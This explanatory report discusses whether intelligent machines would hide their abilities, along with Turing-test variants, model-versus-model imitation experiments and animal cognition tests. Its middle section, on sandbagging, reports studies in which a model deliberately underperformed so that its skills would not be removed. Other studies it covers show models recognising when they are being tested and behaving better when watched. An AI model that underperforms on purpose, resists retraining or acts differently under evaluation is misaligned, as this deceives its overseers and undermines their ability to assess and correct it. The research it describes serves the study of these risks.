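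In *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, the historian of science George Dyson (2015) argues that machines that really think are more likely to be analog than digital. He ends by remarking that real artificial intelligence "will be intelligent enough to not reveal itself". He doesn't explain why, adding only that things will go better if people have faith rather than proof.

In Big Think's *An Intelligent Machine Would Never Reveal to Us Its Intelligence*, an unnamed speaker says that a truly intelligent machine would play dumber than it is, that this is the real test of its intelligence, and that the Turing test is therefore more or less meaningless. The speaker may well be Dyson, since the view is so close to his, but that resemblance is the only evidence.

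Hiding intelligence is useless as a test of intelligence, because a brilliant machine that hides its abilities shows no more intelligence than an object that has none. Even if every machine that could pass the Turing test could also fail it on purpose, it wouldn't follow that a machine that failed could have passed. Most people who play the piano badly are not concert pianists, even though every concert pianist can play badly.

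The saying also assumes that an intelligent machine would want to hide its abilities. Whether hiding would serve a machine depends on what it wants and on what people do with the results. A model that wanted to stay in use should try to do well if developers keep their best models and retire the rest, but it would have a reason to do badly if they locked up or retrained the highest scorers. Intelligence might help a machine work out which situation it was in, but wouldn't by itself make it prefer one outcome to another.

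### The right to remain silent

Warwick and Shah (2016), in *Taking the Fifth Amendment in Turing's Imitation Game*, ask whether a machine could pass the test by never replying, since silence reveals nothing about it. The title refers to the American right not to testify against oneself. They imagine a program that plays a middle-aged person who is sensitive about their age. The judge keeps asking how old it is, and after two polite refusals it stops answering. A person might well do the same, and Warwick and Shah suggest that a truly intelligent machine might be one that knows when to keep quiet.

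They also give real examples from contests they ran. At the Royal Society in June 2014, the chatbot Cleverbot sent nothing for five minutes. The judge said good day, asked whether no response was an answer, remarked that silence was golden, and complimented the player on its great conversation. The judge marked it "Unsure" on the score sheet.

In 2008 at the University of Reading, four of the twelve judges who faced a program called Brother Jerome marked it "Unsure". In one of those games, it told the judge that it was just messing with his head, then sent no more words for over four minutes. Another judge asked whether it was having computer trouble, and a third complained that he hadn't received enough information.

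Warwick and Shah suspect that the machine or the connection had generally broken down, and they don't treat the remark about messing with the judge's head as evidence that a machine was hiding its abilities. The judge who received that remark, the most accurate in the whole series, reported technical problems. Cleverbot can evidently do better than say nothing, since it scored nearly 60% in the 2011 demonstration. So a machine may perform far below its ability without doing so on purpose.

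Warwick and Shah count "Unsure" as a point for the machine because the judge hasn't identified it correctly. This gives the program Brother Jerome four out of twelve, or 33%, which is above the 30% they take from Turing's forecast. They say it would be churlish to claim that the program had passed, but that a rigorous reading of the rules leads to that conclusion. Warwick points out in Scientific American's *Robots Could Hack Turing Test by Keeping Silent* that even a rock could pass by this reasoning.

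This seems to be a problem with the scoring more than with the test. The judges knew that one player was human and the other was a machine. The judge who faced the silent Cleverbot had a fluent conversation with the other player and correctly marked that player as human, so the silent one had to be the machine. If the rules had forced the judge to choose between the two, as they did in San Diego, Cleverbot would have lost. Under those rules, a silent player such as a rock would lose nearly every game. Warwick points out that judges sometimes mistake a human for a machine because the human says something silly, and a silent opponent would then win by default.

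We can learn little about a machine's relative intelligence from a game in which it stays silent, just as we can learn little about a pupil from a blank exam paper. The pupil may know nothing, may have been ill, or may be protesting against the exam, and the paper looks the same in each case.

### What it takes to fail on purpose

To fail a test on purpose, a machine would have to recognize the test, have a reason to fail it, and make its mistakes look like a lack of ability. A pool hustler needs the same things when he loses a few low-stakes games so that a stranger will bet heavily on the next one. He has to know which games to lose and miss his shots in a way that looks like bad play.

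To hide its abilities, a machine would have to recognise that it was being tested. In San Diego that was easy, because both prompts stated that a Turing test was about to begin. In ordinary use, the machine would have to distinguish a tester's questions from a customer's.

A machine would need a motive to fail on purpose. The minimal prompt in the San Diego study told the models to convince the judge, so a motive to fail would have had to come from elsewhere and outweigh that instruction.

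Finally, the machine would have to perform worse than it could and make this look like its best, which is harder than it sounds. The computer scientist Hector Levesque, who told Scientific American that there are ways of fooling a judge that have little to do with intelligence, prefers to test machines with questions that have clearly correct answers. One question asks what was too big when a trophy wouldn't fit in a brown suitcase because "it was too big". If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. A machine gains nothing here by imitating human mistakes, but it could still fail on purpose. Since each question has only two possible answers, someone who knows nothing will be right about half the time. A machine that got twenty such questions wrong in a row would have shown that it knew the answers, because the chance of guessing that badly is about one in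 a million. Psychologists use the same reasoning to catch people who feign memory loss.

Failing the Turing test doesn't by itself hide much. A machine could fail by announcing that it was a machine and then explaining general relativity superbly. The judge would identify it correctly and also learn how able it was. To look weak, it would have to fail by seeming to lack some ability, for example by losing track of the conversation. A machine that only wanted people to think it was no cleverer than they are could pass by posing as a dull teenager. It would need to fail only if it wanted to seem less able than a person, or if passing was itself enough to alarm people, as it presumably would be in the India of Ian McDonald's novel *River of Gods*.

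A machine that performs below its ability is not necessarily hiding anything. GPT-4.5 was able to win its games but lost most of them with the minimal prompt, and nothing suggests that it held back on purpose.

### The odds after a failure

Nobody can rule out that a machine that failed the test was hiding its ability. How likely that is depends on how common such machines are. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 70% of machines lack the ability to pass, 28% have it and try to pass, and 2% have it but hide it. Machines without the ability fail only 90% of the time, because a judge occasionally picks a bad impostor. Machines that have the ability fail 30% of the time if they try to pass and 90% of the time if they hide it.

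Out of 1,000 machines, 700 are unable, and 630 of them fail. Of the 280 that are able and trying, 84 fail. Of the 20 that are hiding their ability, 18 fail. That makes 732 failures, and about 2.5% of them (18) come from machines that are hiding their ability.

| Machine | Before the test | Chance of failing | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to pass | 70% | 90% | 86.1% | 93.2% |
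| Able and trying | 28% | 30% | 11.5% | 4.1% |
| Able and hiding | 2% | 90% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Failing the test raises the probability that the machine is hiding its abilities only from 2% to 2.5%, and only because failure makes it less likely that the machine is able and trying to pass. Unable machines still outnumber hiding ones by 35 to 1, as they did before the test, because both fail equally often. Under these assumptions, the probability that the machine is hiding never goes above 2.8%, however many times it fails.

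Someone who thinks hiding is common will reach a different answer. If 20% of machines hide and 52% are unable, a failure raises the probability of hiding only from 20% to about 25%, so it adds little support for their view. The test can't distinguish a machine that is unable from one that is hiding well, so it can't make hiding likely.

Other evidence could help distinguish a machine that hides an ability from one that lacks it. Suppose the machine that failed the test later solves a problem in ordinary use that requires the ability it seemed to lack. If 60% of hiding machines would solve the problem but only 2% of unable ones would, the odds that the machine was unable rather than hiding fall from 35:1 to about 1.2:1. Even then, the most likely explanation would be that the machine was able, tried to pass and failed by bad luck, provided that such machines solve the problem at least as often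 as hiding ones do.

### Sandbagging in the laboratory

Researchers say a model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately performs below its ability on a test. Most of their experiments use exam questions, which have right answers, so a drop in the score is easy to see.

In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and normally on everything else. The models largely succeeded, which showed that they could fail selectively, though they did so on the researchers' instructions rather than on their own initiative.

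Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, removed that instruction in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). They gave models a set of multiplication problems and let them read some files. According to the files in one version, a very good score would lead the developers to remove the model's skill at arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the problems right when a good score had no such consequence, and 34% when it did. Like the machine Turing had imagined, it gave wrong answers to sums it could do, but its aim was to look weak rather than human. Although nobody had told it to fail, the researchers had written the files from which it learned that a test was coming and that it had a reason to fail. The result therefore shows what a model can do in such a situation, not how often one would arise.

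By 2025, researchers were also measuring whether models could recognise a test without being told. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given a random transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. This is evidence that models can meet one requirement of sandbagging, recognising a test, but not that they meet the others, such as acting on that recognition.

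Recognising a test can also make a model behave better. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to avoid covert actions, including sandbagging. The training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that the models behaved better when they identified a situation as a test. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the models see no sign of a test.

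*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, is the closest work to an imitation game. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Judging the models by their answers alone failed because the underperforming ones imitated a weaker model well. This is like the probability example, except that the judges were experts and people had trained the models to hide their abilities.

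The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before a model's release. When a model does badly, that is a good reason to put the chance that it is hiding its abilities above 0%. But it doesn't justify assuming that any particular model is hiding them, because the clearest cases of sandbagging come from experiments in which people supplied the instruction, the training or the motive.

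There seems to be no published case of a model deliberately failing a Turing test without being told to. The San Diego and Finnish researchers reported none, but they weren't looking for deliberate failure and would have missed it if it was convincing. To look for it, researchers could adapt the arithmetic experiment by taking a model that regularly passes and giving it information, in some games only, that passing would have bad consequences for it. Everything else would stay the same. If the model lost many more of those games than the others, and chance couldn't explain the difference, that would be good evidence that it was failing on purpose.

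## Can imitation be made a fair comparison between any two agents?

In the ordinary Turing test, the machine always imitates and a human always judges. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, May 2026) removes this asymmetry by letting any agent imitate any other. The paper presents its Generalized Turing Test as a possible way to compare two agents' capabilities without a fixed set of exam questions, and includes several theorems and an experiment on nine language models.

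Other researchers had already replaced the humans in Turing's game. In *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* (2012), Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues defined a test in which the judge, the agent to imitate and the agent under test could all be computer programs. They also mention a "canine test", in which dogs have to pick out the dog. *A Formalization of the Turing Test* (2010) proved that no algorithm can construct a passing machine for every possible judge and target. Mitropolsky and colleagues went further by running such a test on real systems and asking when the results form a ranking.

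### The rules

The game compares two types of agent, A and B. A type might be a language model, which can run as many separate copies. One copy of B is the judge and questions a hidden player by text. With probability 1/2 the player is another copy of B, and with probability 1/2 it is an A with instructions to imitate B. The judge then has to say whether the player was a B. If p(A, B) is the probability that the judge is right, then A passes as B, or A ≥ B in symbols, when

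p(A, B) ≤ 1/2 + ε.

ε (epsilon) is a small margin that the experimenter chooses. If ε is 0.05, A passes when the judge is right in at most 55% of games.

Since half of the hidden players are real Bs, p is the average of how often the judge accepts a real B and how often it rejects an impostor. A judge that accepts 90% of real Bs and rejects 30% of impostors is right 60% of the time. A judge that always answers "impostor", always answers "real", or tosses a coin is right half the time, so any imitator will pass with that judge.

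Mitropolsky argues in his essay that an agent A is at least as intelligent as an agent B if B can't tell A from another B. In that case, A can do everything B can do, at least from B's perspective, so A's machinery must be at least as powerful as B's, whatever B is made of. He thinks this may be the only possible definition of relative intelligence, because we can only observe other agents from outside. He compares it to pseudorandom numbers, which a computer produces by a fixed procedure but which work just as well for encryption as truly random numbers if no practical test can tell the two apart.

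The comparison also shows where the argument is weak. Pseudorandom numbers have to pass every practical test, while A only has to answer the questions B asks convincingly. If B has an ability that it never asks about, A can pass without having it.

### Running the test in both directions

To compare A with B, the experimenter has to run the game twice, once with each of them as the judge. There are four possible results:

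| Does A pass as B? | Does B pass as A? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A and B are equal |
| Yes | No | A is greater (A > B) |
| No | Yes | B is greater (B > A) |
| No | No | A and B are not ranked |

The ordinary Turing test, with the machine as A and humans as B, addresses only the question in the first column. A machine that passes may be equal to or greater than humans, and one that fails may be less than humans or unranked. Finding out which would require a human to try to pass as the machine.

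The human would probably fail to imitate the machine. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) uses a human's poor performance at pretending to be a machine as an example of failing for reasons unrelated to intelligence. A language model that can write in dozens of languages could expose almost anyone with a few questions. So under the two-way definition, nearly every language model that passes the Turing test counts as strictly greater than humans. Five minutes of small talk is weak evidence for that conclusion about GPT-4.5. A defender of the definition can reply that such short games never established that GPT-4.5 ≥ humans, because better judges might have caught it. That seems right, but then the first half of the comparison is as hard to establish as before.

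Humans and squirrels belong in the last row of the table, although Mitropolsky wrote in his essay that any two agents are comparable. The later paper claims only a *partial* order, which may leave some pairs unranked.

Comparing a human with a squirrel this way assumes that the squirrel can judge, which is doubtful. If an experimenter counted the squirrel's failure to answer as "real", the squirrel would be right half the time, and a human imitating a squirrel would pass. A stone would pass as a squirrel for the same reason. Since a stone can't judge either, the squirrel would also pass as a stone, and the two would count as equally intelligent. Mitropolsky and colleagues avoid this result by defining an agent as something that exchanges messages in turns. But an agent can exchange messages fluently and still judge poorly, as one of their nine models did.

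### Why passing doesn't carry over

A ranking requires the relation to be *transitive*, meaning that if A ≥ B and B ≥ C, then A ≥ C. A tempting argument for transitivity is that if A can do everything B can do, and B can imitate C, then A can imitate C.

If A can pass as B, and B can pass as C, it doesn't follow that A can pass as C, because A has only shown that it can do what B asked of it. Suppose C, as judge, always starts by setting the hidden player a chess problem. B is good at chess and passes as C. A can't play chess but otherwise writes exactly like B, and it passes as B because B never asks about chess when it is the judge. A still can't pass as C, because it can't solve the chess problem.

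Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had found the same kind of failure in a simpler game called matching pennies. Two players each show a 0 or a 1, and one wins if the digits match while the other wins if they differ. The researchers describe three small programs. The second beats the first and the first beats the third, but the second only ties with the third.

Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that passing does carry over if B sometimes tests the hidden player's ability to imitate C. B would do this by telling the player to act as C, and then questioning it as a C would. If A ≥ B with a margin of α, and B ≥ C with a margin of β, then A ≥ C with a margin of

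ε = α/ζ + β + γ + δ.

The symbols have these meanings:

- α is the most by which B can beat 50% when it judges A's imitation of B.
- β is the most by which C can beat 50% when it judges B's imitation of C.
- ζ is the minimum probability that B, as judge, tells the player to imitate C and then questions it as C would.
- γ limits how far B's behaviour can differ from C's when B takes C's place as judge.
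- δ is the maximum probability that A imitates C worse when someone tells it to do so directly than when it is already pretending to be B.

The theorem also assumes that B does no worse than guessing in its other games.

The first term is a fraction because B only sometimes checks for C. Suppose B beats 50% by x in the games where it checks. Those games make up a share ζ of the total, so B beats 50% by at least ζx overall. But B can't beat 50% by more than α overall, so x is at most α/ζ. The other terms cover the ways C's own test of A might go differently from B's version of it.

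If α is 0.01, ζ is 0.2, β and γ are both 0.02, and δ is 0.01, then

ε = 0.01/0.2 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.10.

C would then be right about A in at most 60% of games. If B checked for C in only 1% of its games, α/ζ would be 1, and the theorem would not limit C's accuracy, since even a perfect judge beats chance by only 0.5.

The theorem concerns an unusual kind of judge. Mitropolsky and colleagues don't claim that any current language model meets its conditions, and their models weren't trained to question a player in this way. They also prove a simpler result for when A's replies are statistically close to B's in every possible conversation. Small differences then just add up from one imitation to the next. But nobody can check this condition, because there are infinitely many possible conversations.

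### Meeting the target first

An agent may fail just because it doesn't know its target, so Mitropolsky and colleagues define a version in which A can question a *specimen*, a separate copy of B, before the game starts. A can't consult the specimen during the game, because it could then forward every question and send back the answers, much as Block's chess player Jones passed moves between two grandmasters.

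Suppose, for example, that every copy of B has the same password stored in its settings, and B always asks the hidden player for it. A will fail the basic test, however able it is, because it doesn't know the password. If A can question a specimen of B first, it can ask for the password and then imitate B perfectly.

The same example also gives an objection to the basic definition. Suppose a second version of a language model differs from the first only in that it knows a password and asks for it when judging. The second version passes as the first, because the first never asks for a password, but the first fails as the second because it doesn't know the password. By the definition, the second version is strictly greater, although it has gained only a password. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had warned that some unintelligent machines may be harder to imitate than many intelligent ones.

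Questioning a specimen solves the problem if the specimen reveals the password. It wouldn't help much if the specimen kept it secret, or if the password were a list of random digits too long to read out. A specimen makes up for the imitator's ignorance of the target, but the imitator must still be able to do what it has learned about. A human who had watched a tame squirrel for a year would still forget where the nuts were.

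Meeting a specimen sometimes made the models worse at imitation. Mitropolsky and colleagues read ten transcripts from pairs where this had happened. The imitator had often reduced the specimen's style to a checklist or slogan, producing a caricature that was easier to spot.

### Nine models imitate each other

The nine models were all available in spring 2026. They ranged from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro down to Ministral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral. Every model played every other as both imitator and judge, and also judged copies of itself. Each pairing among Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played 40 games, and every other pairing played 25, for a total of 2,160. The judge could send up to 40 messages before giving its verdict.

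At ε = 0, the results were far from transitive. When A passed as B and B passed as C, A also passed as C in just under 60% of cases. Some of these failures may be noise, because with 25 or 40 games a single verdict can move a judge from one side of 50% to the other.

Since the relation doesn't put the models in a clear order, Mitropolsky and colleagues also gave each model a *Turing Score*, the average of its fooling score and its judging score. The fooling score is how often the model's imitations succeed, averaged over all the other models as judges. The judging score is how often the model is right when it judges. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had recommended averages for the same reason, and also suggested ratings like those of chess players.

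The resulting ranking was close to those of three public leaderboards: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and LiveBench, which score models on sets of tasks, and Arena, which ranks them by which answers people prefer. Mitropolsky and colleagues call this agreement remarkable, since nobody gave the models exam questions or told the judges what a good answer was. The agreement does count in the test's favour, but the nine models differed so much in ability that many rough measures would have put the large ones near the top and Ministral near the bottom.

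GPT-5.4 had a fooling score of 0.907 and a judging score of only 0.550. The results for the three leading models show why:

| Judge | Accepted its own copies | Caught GPT-5.4 | Caught Gemini 3.1 Pro | Caught Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 39 | – | 36 of 38 | 39 of 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38 of 40 | 12 of 40 | – | 23 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 22 of 40 | – |

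As a judge, GPT-5.4 rejected nearly every player. Its score implies that it caught about 92% of all impostors, but it also rejected 82% of the real GPT-5.4s. Even if it rejected an imitator every time, its mistakes about the real copies would hold its accuracy to 59%. Any imitator, including Ministral, would therefore pass as GPT-5.4 at ε = 0.1, no matter what it wrote.

These figures also show a real failure of transitivity. At ε = 0.1, Gemini passes as GPT-5.4, because GPT-5.4 is right about it only 56% of the time. GPT-5.4 passes as Opus, which never caught it. But Gemini doesn't pass as Opus, because Opus is right about Gemini 76% of the time. Transitivity fails because GPT-5.4 is a good imitator but a bad judge, so passing as GPT-5.4 shows much less than GPT-5.4 passing as Opus does.

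Gemini is also right about Opus 76% of the time. Neither model passes as the other unless ε is above 0.26, so at any reasonable margin the test can't rank them, just as it can't rank humans and squirrels. Both are near the top of the field, and each has habits that the other can't reliably copy.

Mitropolsky and colleagues assume that every agent tries to do well, but they point out that a judge could answer at random and an imitator could give itself away on purpose. A machine could do either to hide its abilities. A strong model that judged at random would let every weaker model pass as it, so the test would never rank it above any of them.

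### Ability or style?

The test's agreement with the leaderboards suggests that it partly reflects capability, but the transcripts suggest that it also reflects much else. In the games where Mitropolsky and colleagues found an identifiable probe, the judge asked about style or identity 88.5% of the time and relied on substantive questions alone, such as problems in mathematics, science or logic, only 7.2% of the time. The model judges asked substantive questions more often than human judges have in ordinary Turing tests, but usually alongside questions about what kind of model the player was.

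In some games, the players discussed the imitation itself. In one, Opus asked a hidden player whether it was performing "Claude-ness" more than usual. The player, Gemini, admitted that it had been exaggerating Claude's quirks. Opus decided that a reflective Claude would write just that, and accepted the player as Claude. In another game, Gemini asked an impostor for a haiku about its true identity, and the impostor, Opus, ended it with "Claude beneath the veil".

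French's complaint that a player's verbal habits reveal little about its reasoning may apply more strongly here than in the ordinary Turing test. People write in so many ways that an impostor posing as a human only has to fall somewhere within that range, but one posing as Opus has to match the habits of a single model, and the judge shares those habits.

Mitropolsky and colleagues tested how much style mattered by changing the judge's instructions. In one condition, the judge could not ask about identity or use cues such as tone, formatting and favourite phrases, and had to ask at least one substantive question. In another, it also had to choose the hardest questions whose answers it could check. These are the shares of impostors that Opus caught:

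| Impostor posing as Opus | Ordinary instructions | Style cues banned | Style cues banned, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 of 40 (55%) | 1 of 25 (4%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Qwen3 32B | 24 of 25 (96%) | 7 of 25 (28%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Ministral 8B | 25 of 25 (100%) | 24 of 25 (96%) | 24 of 25 (96%) |

Most of Opus's success against Gemini and against Qwen, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, depended on style. When style cues are banned, Opus is right about Gemini only 52% of the time, so Gemini passes as Opus at ε = 0.05. The same two models can therefore satisfy the definition or fail it, depending on which cues the judge uses.

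The results in the right-hand column are more favorable to the test. When Opus had to ask hard questions, it caught the smallest model almost every time, the mid-sized one more often than not, and the strongest one rarely. We would expect roughly this pattern if the judge were testing ability. But Opus is only one judge. When Gemini judged Qwen, it caught all 25 impostors under the ordinary instructions, 22 with style cues banned, and only 15 when it also had to ask hard questions. Perhaps it chose questions that Qwen could answer too.

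Rewording the instructions without changing their content made little difference. Only one of the nine comparisons among the three leading models changed by more than chance could easily explain. In that comparison, Opus caught GPT-5.4 in 3 of 20 games instead of 0 of 40.

Mitropolsky and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They warn that the estimates for single pairs are uncertain and that the results depend on the prompts, the settings and the length of the games. They also say that agreement with the leaderboards doesn't establish that the test measures one underlying quantity such as general intelligence.

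They are more hopeful about the future, because once imitators learn to copy style well, judges that still want to catch them will have to ask about something harder to copy. Mitropolsky similarly argues that publicity could improve an imitation game by teaching models to ask better questions. A test made of fixed questions gets worse once the answers are online, but the judge in an imitation game can always ask something new. Judges might improve in these ways, but a developer who wanted its model to be hard to imitate could instead train it to have more quirks, which would be much cheaper than making it more intelligent.

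### Bringing in an outside judge

In the basic test, B is both the agent being imitated and the judge, so the comparison is unreliable if B judges badly. Mitropolsky and colleagues also define a Universal Turing Test, in which a third agent, D, judges whether the hidden player is a real B or an A imitating B. A zoologist could then judge in place of the squirrel, and would reject both the human posing as a squirrel and the squirrel posing as a human.

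An outside judge also makes transitivity easier to prove. The judge stays the same throughout, so the result no longer depends on whether B asks the questions that C would ask. The judge does still have to use much the same methods whether it is looking for a B or for a C. If it does so with probability at least ζ, the margins α and β combine to give

ε = ½(1/ζ − 1) + α/ζ + β.

With ζ at 0.99 and both α and β at 0.02, ε comes to about 0.045.

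The ranking then depends on which agent is D, the outside judge. Mitropolsky and colleagues tried four models as judges and scored the others on how well they imitated and how hard they were to imitate. As judge, Opus separated the models widely, giving GPT-5.4 a score of 0.770 and Qwen 0.287. Gemini called almost everything an impostor, so the scores it gave all fell between 0.483 and 0.517. Opus ranked first of four when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge and last when Qwen was.

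One could reasonably trust Opus's ranking more, because Opus told the models apart and the other judges mostly didn't. Mitropolsky and colleagues suggest that being able to tell other agents apart may be a sign of intelligence. But to choose the judge on those grounds, the experimenter needs some idea, before the comparison starts, of which agents are good at judging.

### Back to the squirrels

The two-way definition never ranks A below B just because A failed to imitate B, so the squirrel argument is not a counterexample to it. But the argument does limit how much we can learn from the definition. The more two minds differ in their habits, the more likely they are to fail to imitate each other and remain unranked, even if one is far more able.

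The argument is a much stronger objection to the Turing Scores, because they count every failed imitation as a loss. Suppose a pool of nine agents contains a human and eight species of squirrel that can follow the instructions. The squirrels can't tell one species from another, but they always recognise a human. The human never makes a mistake as judge.

Each squirrel fools the seven other squirrels but not the human, so its fooling score is 7/8, or 0.875. As judge, it always accepts its own species but catches only one of the eight impostors, the human, so its judging score is the average of 1 and 1/8, about 0.56. Its Turing Score is about 0.72. The human has a perfect judging score of 1 but fools nobody, so its Turing Score is 0.5 and it comes last. Under the two-way definition, the same games make the eight squirrels equal to each other and leave the human unranked.

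## Can unlike minds be placed on one scale of intelligence?

Imitation doesn't rank a human and a squirrel, but an experimenter could set them both tasks and compare their scores. Psychologists have long compared animals this way, but it is easy to get wrong. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, warn that tests designed by people may favour human senses, movements and motives. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses. The experimenter also can't explain the task to an animal. She has to reward it for the right behaviour until it learns the task, and if it never does, she may not know whether it couldn't do the task or didn't understand it.

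### An elephant at the mirror

The psychologist Gordon Gallup devised the mirror test to find out whether chimpanzees recognise themselves. The experimenter puts a mark on a part of the animal's body that it can see only in a mirror. The animal passes if it uses the mirror to touch the mark.

Two Asian elephants failed an early version of the mirror test, although they could use a mirror to find food, as Lei (2023) notes in the review *Sociality and self-awareness in animals*. In *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006) suspected that the elephants failed because the mirror was fairly small and well out of reach of their trunks, so they couldn't explore it. At the Bronx Zoo, the researchers put up an elephant-proof mirror 244 centimetres square and let three adult females, Happy, Maxine and Patty, walk up to it.

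Maxine and Patty tried to climb the wall to see what was behind the mirror. All three elephants later behaved as though they were testing the mirror, for example by bringing food over and eating in front of it. Keepers then painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible cross, in nearly identical paint, on the other. Happy touched her head twelve times while at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it. Every touch landed on or within 20 centimetres of the white cross, and none landed near the invisible one. If each touch had been equally likely to land on either side, this would happen about once in 4,000 tries.

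The new mirror was both larger and within reach, and the elephants were different ones, so the experiment doesn't show that a bigger mirror revealed an ability the smaller one had hidden. Maxine and Patty also failed with the large mirror, and Happy passed only on the first day that keepers marked her. Plotnik and colleagues reply that fewer than half of chimpanzees pass in some studies, and that animals soon lose interest in a mark that doesn't matter. They add that elephants throw mud and dust over themselves, so a spot of paint may be trivial to them. This is plausible, but it would explain away almost any failure, which makes the claim about elephants hard to refute.

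Researchers still disagree about the result. Lei calls the evidence for elephants "very uncertain" because it rests on one animal. Gallup and Anderson (2020), in *Self-Recognition in Animals*, accept only humans and some great apes as clear cases of self-recognition. *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales* (Mildener, Buchman and colleagues, 2026) still lists Asian elephants among the species with evidence of it, though Reiss co-wrote both that paper and the elephant study.

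A different kind of test may suit elephants better than the mirror test. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, had elephants stand on a mat, pick up a stick tied to it, and pass the stick to an experimenter. They could do this only if they stepped off the mat first. The elephants stepped off significantly more often than in control trials where they didn't need to. That shows some grasp of where their own bodies are, which is a different ability from recognising a reflection, and their failures in the mirror test didn't reveal it.

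The best reason to interpret those failures cautiously is that human children can fail too. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* cites research in which only two of 82 children in rural Kenya passed the mirror test or paid any attention to the mark. Nobody concludes that the other 80 didn't know who they were, since they may have had little experience with mirrors, or their upbringing may have taught them to respond differently.

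### Ayumu and the students

A test can also make an animal look better than it is, at least compared with us. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) reported that a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, had beaten nine university students at a memory game. Five different numerals between 1 and 9 appear at random places on a touch screen, and a fraction of a second later white squares cover them. The player then has to touch the squares in ascending order of the hidden numerals. Someone who guessed would get the whole sequence right once in 120 tries.

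The numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The shortest time is about as long as one eye movement, so the player can't look around the screen. The students did worse as the time got shorter, while Ayumu did about equally well at all three. At 210 milliseconds he was right about 79% of the time, far more often than any of the students.

Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better memory for numerals than adult humans. But Ayumu was the best of the six chimpanzees they had trained, and his mother, Ai, scored below the students' average on the same task. More seriously, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) pointed out in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* that Ayumu had practised for many sessions before the final measurements, while the students hadn't practised at all. When two people did practise, they became as accurate as Ayumu.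 Two people is a tiny sample, but it is enough to refute the claim that adult humans can't match Ayumu.

For *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the game online, and about 170 people played it. With five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, 66 of the players had an average within 5% of Ayumu's. This comparison favors the humans, because the researchers selected those 66 for getting more than 75% of their five-numeral trials right, and because the game was easier than the original, with numerals that always ran from 1 without gaps. With nine numerals, the players succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts, and the best player managed 18%. Roberts and Quillinan cite reports of chimpanzees getting eight numerals right 80% of the time, and conclude that people are better at the task than the 2007 experiment suggested but still not as good as chimpanzees.

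That may be right. The best player at nine numerals had made only 174 attempts, while the chimpanzees had spent years on numeral tasks, so nobody knows how good a person could become. In a later study, *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Ayumu took about 700 milliseconds to respond to a set of four numerals and the humans took between 1,000 and 1,500, but the humans were again beginners.

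If all this were settled in Ayumu's favour, he would have a better memory for briefly shown numerals than any student, but the students would still be better at law, cooking and organising a trip to Kyoto. A fair test of one ability ranks two minds only on that ability.

### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that there is no ladder of intelligence of the kind discussions of AI often assume. The supposed ladder runs from "narrow" systems that do one thing, through machines with human-level general intelligence, to a superintelligence that beats us at practically everything. Under the paper's definition of intelligence, which is close to the working definition adopted at the start of this report, an agent is more *generally* intelligent if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments.

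They argue that nobody can turn this into a single number without making arbitrary choices. That would require listing all the kinds of task, deciding how much each one matters, measuring the agent on every one, and combining the results. If Model X does this and gives a machine an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different figure. Using humans as the yardstick doesn't help, because it favours whatever our species happens to be good at. We learn languages easily, but we have a tiny working memory and can't dodge softballs while hovering in place, and we would score poorly by a dolphin's standards.

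Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore suggest sorting minds by how familiar they are to us. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and an AI's is stranger than either. A *strange intelligence* combines superhuman and subhuman performance in a pattern we don't see in people, sometimes within a single field. On their account, the Turing test measures how familiar a mind seems from its speech. This explains much about the test's results. A machine can become more familiar without becoming more able, as GPT-4.5 did when it received a persona, and an able machine can fail because it is strange.

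Their examples of strangeness include language models that score above the human average on IQ tests but have trouble with tasks like counting. Particular weaknesses soon disappear because developers notice them and train them away. The general pattern of uneven ability remained in spring 2026, when GPT-5.4 fooled other models in about nine out of ten of its imitations but, as a judge, rejected most copies of itself.

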